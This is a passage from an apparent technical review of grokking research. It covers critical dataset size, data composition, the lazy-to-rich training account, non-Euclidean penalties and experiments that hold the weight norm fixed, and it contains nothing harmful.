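If a network has not generalized when training stops, its training set may be below the critical size, or the network may only need more training. The delay before generalization grows steeply as the training set shrinks, but many later studies defined the critical size by whether networks generalized within a fixed training time.

Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) reported in *When Data Falls Short* that networks generalized below the critical threshold when trained by distillation, in which a "student" network learns from the output probabilities of a trained "teacher". The teacher had grokked addition modulo 113 from 35 percent of the pairs, and the student learned addition modulo 107 from 20 percent. The student generalized quickly, even as its weight norm rose, whereas a network trained without the teacher had not generalized after 30,000 iterations,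 with or without weight decay.

Singh and colleagues put the threshold at 25 percent of the data, citing Varma and colleagues among others, because they saw no grokking at or below that level within 15,000 to 30,000 iterations. Varma and colleagues' sweep used 12 to 16 percent of the table, and many of those networks eventually generalized. The network with 1,532 examples took 18 million epochs, at least 600 times as long as Singh and colleagues trained. Singh and colleagues' distilled student had about 2,290 examples, more than any network in that sweep. The comparison is rough because the two groups used different loss functions and batch sizes. Still, the 25 percent threshold may mark where grokking becomes too slow to see in a short run. If so, the distillation result would show that distillation speeds up generalization, not that a network can generalize where memorization is more efficient.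 The student also learned from the teacher's probabilities, which carry information that ordinary labels lack, and the theory's argument covers only ordinary labels.

Other estimates have the same limitation. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) reports that grokking time on addition modulo 113 and division modulo 97 is roughly proportional to the inverse square of training-set size. By that rule, cutting the training set from 30 to 12 percent would make grokking about 6.5 times slower. Nanda and colleagues' network, which took about 10,000 epochs at 30 percent, would need about 65,000 at 12 percent, far fewer than 18 million. The study counted any run longer than 150,000 steps as a failure to grok, so its rule does not describe training sets close to the threshold.

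A time limit can also make the threshold seem to depend on weight decay. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* reports that weight decay below about 1 suppresses generalization no matter how long training lasts. Ootani, in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), trained a transformer with about 12,000 parameters for at most 1,500 epochs. As weight decay increased, the share of runs that generalized rose from 20 to 90 percent and then fell to zero. Neither result contradicts the finding that ungrokking networks end at the same accuracy under different decay strengths, because weaker decay slows generalization and so fewer networks generalize before training stops.

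The required fraction of data also varies between tasks. Ootani found that the small transformer needed about 10 percent of the possible inputs for one four-number calculation modulo 7, and 20 to 40 percent for the same calculation modulo 10. A threshold based on one or two runs is unreliable. Changing only the number of processor threads reversed the outcome in 49 of 300 comparisons between runs with the same seed, although the average success rate did not detectably change.

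### Data size and data composition

The argument for a critical size assumes that the generalizing circuit needs no extra parameter norm to handle new examples. This holds for an addition table, where one rule gives every answer, but not for facts about the world. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on invented facts about 2,000 entities. Some facts were single links, such as a person's employer or a company's home city. Others combined two links, such as the city of a person's employer. They tested whether the models could combine known links in ways that had not occurred in training.

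When Wang and colleagues trained a network on 7.2 combined facts for each single fact, it fitted the training data after about 14,000 steps, but its test accuracy had not exceeded 9.2 percent by then. It approached perfect test accuracy only after about 50 times as many steps. With 18 combined facts per single fact, it reached 96.7 percent before it had finished fitting the training data. When they added entities but kept the ratio fixed, the larger training set did not speed up generalization relative to memorization. They proposed replacing the idea of a critical data size with that of a critical data distribution.

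Wang and colleagues still rely on circuit efficiency in their own explanation. With A single facts and φ combined facts for each, a memorizing circuit has to store A(1 + φ) facts. The generalizing circuit they found looks up the first link in its lower layers and the second in its upper layers, so it stores each single fact at most twice, or 2A in total. The memorizing circuit therefore stores at least (1 + φ)/2 times as much, whatever the value of A. This ratio is 4.1 when φ is 7.2 and 9.5 when φ is 18. Adding entities enlarges both circuits in proportion, while adding combinations of known facts enlarges mainly the memorizing one. In modular addition, every new example is a combination of known facts, so the effects of training-set size and composition cannot be separated. The count of stored facts is only a stand-in for parameter norm, which Wang and colleagues did not measure for the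 separate circuits.

The same circuit explains why, even after 2 million steps, the network could not combine single facts that never occurred in any combination during training. Training never required the network to store those facts in its upper layers, where the second lookup takes place.

In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) returned to this case with transformers that reuse the same layers. These networks learned to combine such facts, but only after about 1 million steps. When the training data included combinations that used each of these facts in both positions, the networks developed the same two-step lookup within 300,000 steps and without a long delay. When the added combinations used the facts only in the second position, test accuracy still rose late, but the networks reached the answer without identifying the intermediate entity. A network can thus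 show the learning curve of grokking without forming the generalizing circuit that researchers expect.

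## Weight norm, lazy-to-rich training and grokking without weight decay, 2023 to 2026

The efficiency theory relies on weight decay, but networks can also grok without it. Varma and colleagues called this the biggest limitation of their explanation and accepted that it makes the theory incomplete but not wrong. They suggested that gradient descent has a regularizing effect that also favors the generalizing circuit. The speed of the switch to that circuit would then depend on the sum of this effect and weight decay, so weaker decay would slow grokking without preventing it.

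They did not test the suggestion, but it has some theoretical backing for classification. Lyu and Li, whom they cited, showed in 2019 that gradient descent on losses like cross-entropy drives many networks toward a large margin relative to their weight norm. The margin is the gap between the right answer's logit and the highest wrong one. A large margin for a given norm is close to what Varma and colleagues mean by efficiency. If this is the missing effect, a network could become more efficient while its norm grows.

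Varma and colleagues also used their theory to explain the results in *Omnigrok*. On tasks such as image recognition, they expect efficient generalizing circuits to exist, and oversized initial weights make those circuits slow to learn, which is the remaining condition for grokking. On algorithmic tasks, they expect something other than large initial weights to slow the generalizing circuit. Most of their own networks grokked without slingshots.

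### Lazy and rich training

A month later, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues at Harvard proposed a different cause in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023). They argued that a network groks when it first fits the training data with the features it had at initialization and only later learns better ones.

Fitting data with nearly unchanged features is called lazy training. If the weights w stay close to their initial values w₀, the network's output f on an input x is approximately

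f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + g(x) · (w − w₀)

where g(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights at initialization. This linearized model can still compute nonlinear functions of x, but it is linear in the weights. The entries of g(x) act as fixed features, and training only decides how much of each to use. In rich training, the features themselves change.

The neural tangent kernel measures how similar two inputs look to a lazy network:

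K(x, x′) = g(x) · g(x′)

The kernel determines how much a training step on x′ changes the output for x. Learning one answer helps with others when the kernel's measure of similarity matches the task. Otherwise, the network can fit its training examples and still fail on new ones.

Kumar and colleagues gave three conditions for grokking. The initial kernel must be misaligned with the task, the network must start training in the lazy regime, and the training set must be large enough for generalization but not so large that test loss follows training loss from the start.

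### A quadratic task

Kumar and colleagues' main example is a regression task in which the target is half the square of a weighted sum of D random inputs. The hidden units apply the function h + (ε/2)h², so the network can represent the target, but for small ε its initial kernel strongly favors linear functions. A lazy network needs on the order of D² examples to learn a quadratic, whereas earlier theory suggested that a feature-learning network needs only about D. They therefore expected grokking when the number of training examples was between these two values.

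The network trained on 120 examples with plain gradient descent and no weight decay. The test loss first rose, because the network was fitting a linear function to a quadratic target. After 1,000 to 2,000 epochs, the hidden weights began to line up with the direction that determines the target, and the test loss fell. The network never generalized with 50 examples, and it generalized without a delay with 500.

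Reducing ε made the initial kernel fit the task less well and lengthened the delay. It also lowered the final test loss, because a network with poor initial features has to learn good ones.

Kumar and colleagues also varied the alignment by replacing the labels with patterns taken from the initial kernel, ranked by how easily the kernel learns them. The network generalized at once on the easiest pattern, grokked on the 70th and never generalized on the 100th.

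### The output scale

To control laziness directly, Kumar and colleagues multiplied the network's output by a constant α, after subtracting its initial value:

output = α · [f(w, x) − f(w₀, x)]

With a large α, a small movement of the weights is enough to fit the data, so the features hardly change. The learning rate was divided by α² so that the output changed at the same initial speed for every α. Raising α lengthened the delay before generalization, and lowering it far enough removed the delay. In the limit of infinite α, the network stays lazy and never reaches the better solution.

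This suggests another explanation for the results in *Omnigrok*, because enlarging the initial weights also makes a network lazier. In a two-layer network, doubling them has about the same effect as quadrupling α. When Kumar and colleagues lowered α in the MNIST set-up but kept the enlarged initial weights, the delay in generalization disappeared. Large initial weights therefore delay generalization by making the network lazy, and a network can have them without grokking.

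The output scale α also controlled the delay in Nanda and colleagues' transformer for modular addition. At α = 0.5 and a weight decay of 1, the network grokked after a long delay. Raising the weight decay to 5 removed the delay, and then raising α to 1.4 brought it back. Kumar and colleagues argue that weight decay keeps changing the kernel, so the network cannot stay lazy for long. The kernel changes at a rate proportional to the strength of the weight decay, which would account for the inverse relation between weight decay and delay in *Omnigrok*. *Omnigrok*'s formula gives the same relation, so the relation cannot be used to choose between the two explanations.

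The lazy-to-rich account is also weakest for the transformer, which grokked even though its loss departed from the linearized model's early in training. Kumar and colleagues concluded that the transition from lazy to rich training is "a sufficient but not necessary mechanism". They showed that α changes the length of the delay in transformers trained on modular addition, the task behind most of the evidence for circuit efficiency, but they did not show that these networks memorize by lazy training.

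### A network that groks while its norm rises

Kumar and colleagues accepted two of the three ingredients in the efficiency theory. They matched the memorizing and generalizing circuits to the lazy and rich regimes, and the slow growth of the generalizing circuit to late feature learning. They rejected the third ingredient, the claim that the generalizing circuit replaces the memorizing one because it needs less parameter norm.

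Their counterexample is a network with one hidden layer of 100 units, trained on 90 percent of the table for addition modulo 23. They used plain gradient descent, squared error and no weight decay. Like the network in the quadratic task, this one grokked while its weight norm increased. Grokking therefore requires neither a falling weight norm nor the instabilities of adaptive optimizers such as Adam.

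The result is weaker evidence against circuit efficiency, because Varma and colleagues claimed only that efficiency is part of the explanation for networks trained with cross-entropy and weight decay, and the counterexample uses neither. Squared error sets a fixed target for each output, so making the logits ever larger does not keep reducing the loss.

Kumar and colleagues also compared the norm at the end of a run with the norm earlier in that run, when the network fitted the data less exactly and still had much of its random initial weight. Comparing the efficiency of the two circuits would require measuring each one separately at equal outputs, as Varma and colleagues did.

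Ungrokking favors the efficiency theory, because neither the lazy-to-rich account nor the representation-learning account explains why a network should lose good features when some examples are removed. But lazy training could explain why generalizing circuits form slowly, which the efficiency theory does not explain. The efficiency and lazy-to-rich accounts can therefore both be partly right, although neither group has shown this.

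### Penalties other than weight decay

Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025), in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, replaced weight decay with other penalties. One was the ℓ₁ norm, the sum of the weights' absolute values, which favors solutions with many zero weights. Another was the nuclear norm, which favors weight matrices of low rank, whose rows are all combinations of a few patterns.

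Networks trained on 40 percent of the addition table modulo 97 grokked under either penalty. With the ℓ₁ penalty, the ordinary weight norm rose after memorization while the network went on to generalize. Notsawo and colleagues proved that, for a small enough penalty and under certain conditions on the loss, training first fits the data near the starting point. Reducing the penalized quantity then takes a number of steps inversely proportional to the learning rate times the penalty strength. The theorem gives the length of the delay but assumes that a lower penalty goes with better generalization.

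Their simplest example shows that this assumption can fail for weight decay. The task is to recover a list of 100 numbers, only five of them nonzero, from 30 linear measurements that many other lists also fit. With a small ℓ₁ penalty, gradient descent first found a wrong list that fit the measurements, and much later the right one. With weight decay alone, it settled on the fitting list with the smallest Euclidean norm, which is wrong because it spreads the values over many entries. The solution that generalizes has a larger norm, so it is less efficient by Varma and colleagues' measure.

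Notsawo and colleagues found that a model that represents each number as a product of two or more factors does grok when it has large initial values and a little weight decay. To see why, suppose the lists (3, 0) and (2, 2) both fit the data, and the penalty is half the sum of the squared parameters. If each number is a single parameter, the penalties are 4.5 and 4, so weight decay favors (2, 2). If each number is a product of two factors, the penalty is smallest when the factors are equal, as in 3 = √3 × √3. The penalties are then 3 and 4, so weight decay favors the sparse list, (3, 0). Whether the generalizing solution is efficient therefore depends on the architecture as well as the task.

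With small initial values, the factored model recovered sparse lists without an explicit penalty. Varma and colleagues had suggested this kind of implicit regularization, though the factored model is much simpler than theirs and its regularization favors sparsity.

These results limit the original efficiency theory, which considers only parameter norm, but they are compatible with a broader version. Varma and colleagues had written that similar arguments might hold for other kinds of regularization, and Varma suggested to Filan that circuits might also differ in how much of the network's capacity they use or how well they withstand interference from other circuits.

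### Fast fitting and slow norm reduction

Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, proved a general result for gradient descent with infinitesimally small steps and ordinary weight decay of strength λ close to zero. At first, the weights follow nearly the same path as they would without decay, until they reach a connected set of solutions that all locally minimize the training loss. After a time of about 1/λ, they begin to move along this set in the direction that most reduces their norm, while the training loss stays at its minimum.

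They illustrated this by training a model on half the entries of a 20-by-20 table built from three underlying patterns. The model fitted those entries almost immediately, but used more patterns than necessary. Much later, the extra patterns faded and the model recovered the whole table. The model is a product of two matrices, so weight decay on those matrices favors low rank in the same way that it favors sparsity in the factored lists.

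This theorem supports one step of the efficiency theory, that weight decay can keep improving a network that already fits its data. In regression, all perfect fits give the same outputs on the training data, so the one with the smallest norm is also the most efficient. But the theorem concerns only optimization, and Boursier and colleagues said it does not by itself imply better test performance. It also excludes classification tasks that a network can fit perfectly, including those in Varma and colleagues' experiments, because without decay the weights grow forever on such tasks.

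Boursier and colleagues also wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, grokking cannot occur in regression without weight decay. Kumar and colleagues' quadratic task appears to contradict this, but the two groups probably mean different things by fitting the data. Once the squared error on the training set is exactly zero, the gradient is also zero, so without weight decay the weights stop changing. Kumar and colleagues' network had a low but nonzero training loss when its test loss began to fall, and the remaining error could still drive feature learning.

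### Holding the norm fixed

If a falling weight norm causes grokking, a network whose norm cannot fall should not grok. Truong, Doan and colleagues tested this in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) by training a small network on 40 percent of the addition table modulo 59. Without intervention, the network generalized when its norm had fallen to about 54.6. They then repeated the training from the same starting points, but after memorization they rescaled the weights at every step to hold the norm at a chosen multiple of that value.

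The network grokked at every norm they tried. The table gives the median over 16 seeds at the lowest learning rate.

| Norm held at | Steps to generalize |
|---|---|
| 0.85 × the usual value | 1,492 |
| 1.00 × | 4,077 |
| 1.15 × | 13,426 |
| 1.30 × | 27,925 |

Within this range, each increase of a tenth of the usual value roughly doubled the time, although the growth slowed at the upper end. Raising the learning rate eightfold shortened training by a factor of only 1.7 to 3.2. If training had stopped at 20,000 steps, none of the networks held at 1.30 would have generalized, and a high norm would have seemed to prevent grokking altogether.

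This contradicts a strict reading of *Omnigrok*, in which a network generalizes only once its norm has fallen to a particular value, but it supports the weaker claim that the norm controls how long generalization takes. Rescaling the weights once had little effect, because training soon returned the norm to its usual path.

The result is compatible with circuit efficiency and may even support it. Weight decay shrinks all the weight matrices by one factor and the rescaling enlarges them all by another, so the two nearly cancel. The network cannot lower its norm, but under cross-entropy it can still lower its loss by getting larger logits from the same norm, which means shifting to the more efficient circuit. Truong and colleagues did not measure the circuits, so this is an inference. They also did not derive the exponential delay. Larger weights usually produce larger logits, and the cross-entropy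 gradient shrinks exponentially as the margin grows, which may partly explain the delay. Adam's rescaling of small gradients should offset some of this effect.

The pattern has exceptions. With modulus 31, networks held at 0.85 of their usual norm did not generalize within the allotted steps. In a transformer with layer normalization, which rescales internal values to a standard size, holding the norm of any one group of weights fixed had only a weak effect. Without layer normalization, the exponential delay returned and was about twice as steep. Total parameter norm is also a doubtful measure of a circuit's efficiency where normalization cancels the scale of the weights.

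### Ungrokking without weight decay

Prakash and Martin observed a late collapse on MNIST, without weight decay and on unchanged data. This is harder to reconcile with Varma and colleagues' suggestion about implicit regularization, because if gradient descent had favored the generalizing circuit throughout, the network should not have lost it.

To look for the cause of the fall in test accuracy, Prakash and Martin shuffled the entries of each weight matrix and compared the shuffled matrix's spectrum with that of a random matrix. More outliers appeared as accuracy fell, and they traced some to individual memorized training examples. That looks like a return to memorization, but they did not measure how much weight norm the memorizing and generalizing solutions each needed.

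Filan proposed a more direct test in 2024, in which a network that has grokked without weight decay is trained further on subsets of the data of different sizes. If some other form of efficiency replaces parameter norm, the network should ungrok when the subset is below a critical size and keep its accuracy when the subset is larger. Varma agreed that the theory predicts this, but cautioned that dataset size might not be the right quantity to vary for every kind of efficiency. Filan replied that memorization should become less efficient with more data on any such measure, and Varma agreed, provided that training selects the most efficient circuit. They thought training might not do so when efficiency depends on a property such as robustness to dropout, which may be harder for gradient descent to optimize than the norm.

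A network trained by plain gradient descent with squared error, like Kumar and colleagues', would be unsuitable for this test. Once it fits every example exactly, removing some of them produces no gradient, so its weights should not change. Cross-entropy avoids this problem because it never reaches zero. The test would also need a control network that keeps training on the full training set for the same number of steps, since Prakash and Martin's network collapsed without losing any data. A collapse that occurs only below a particular subset size, and not in the control, would be evidence that efficiency also matters without weight decay.
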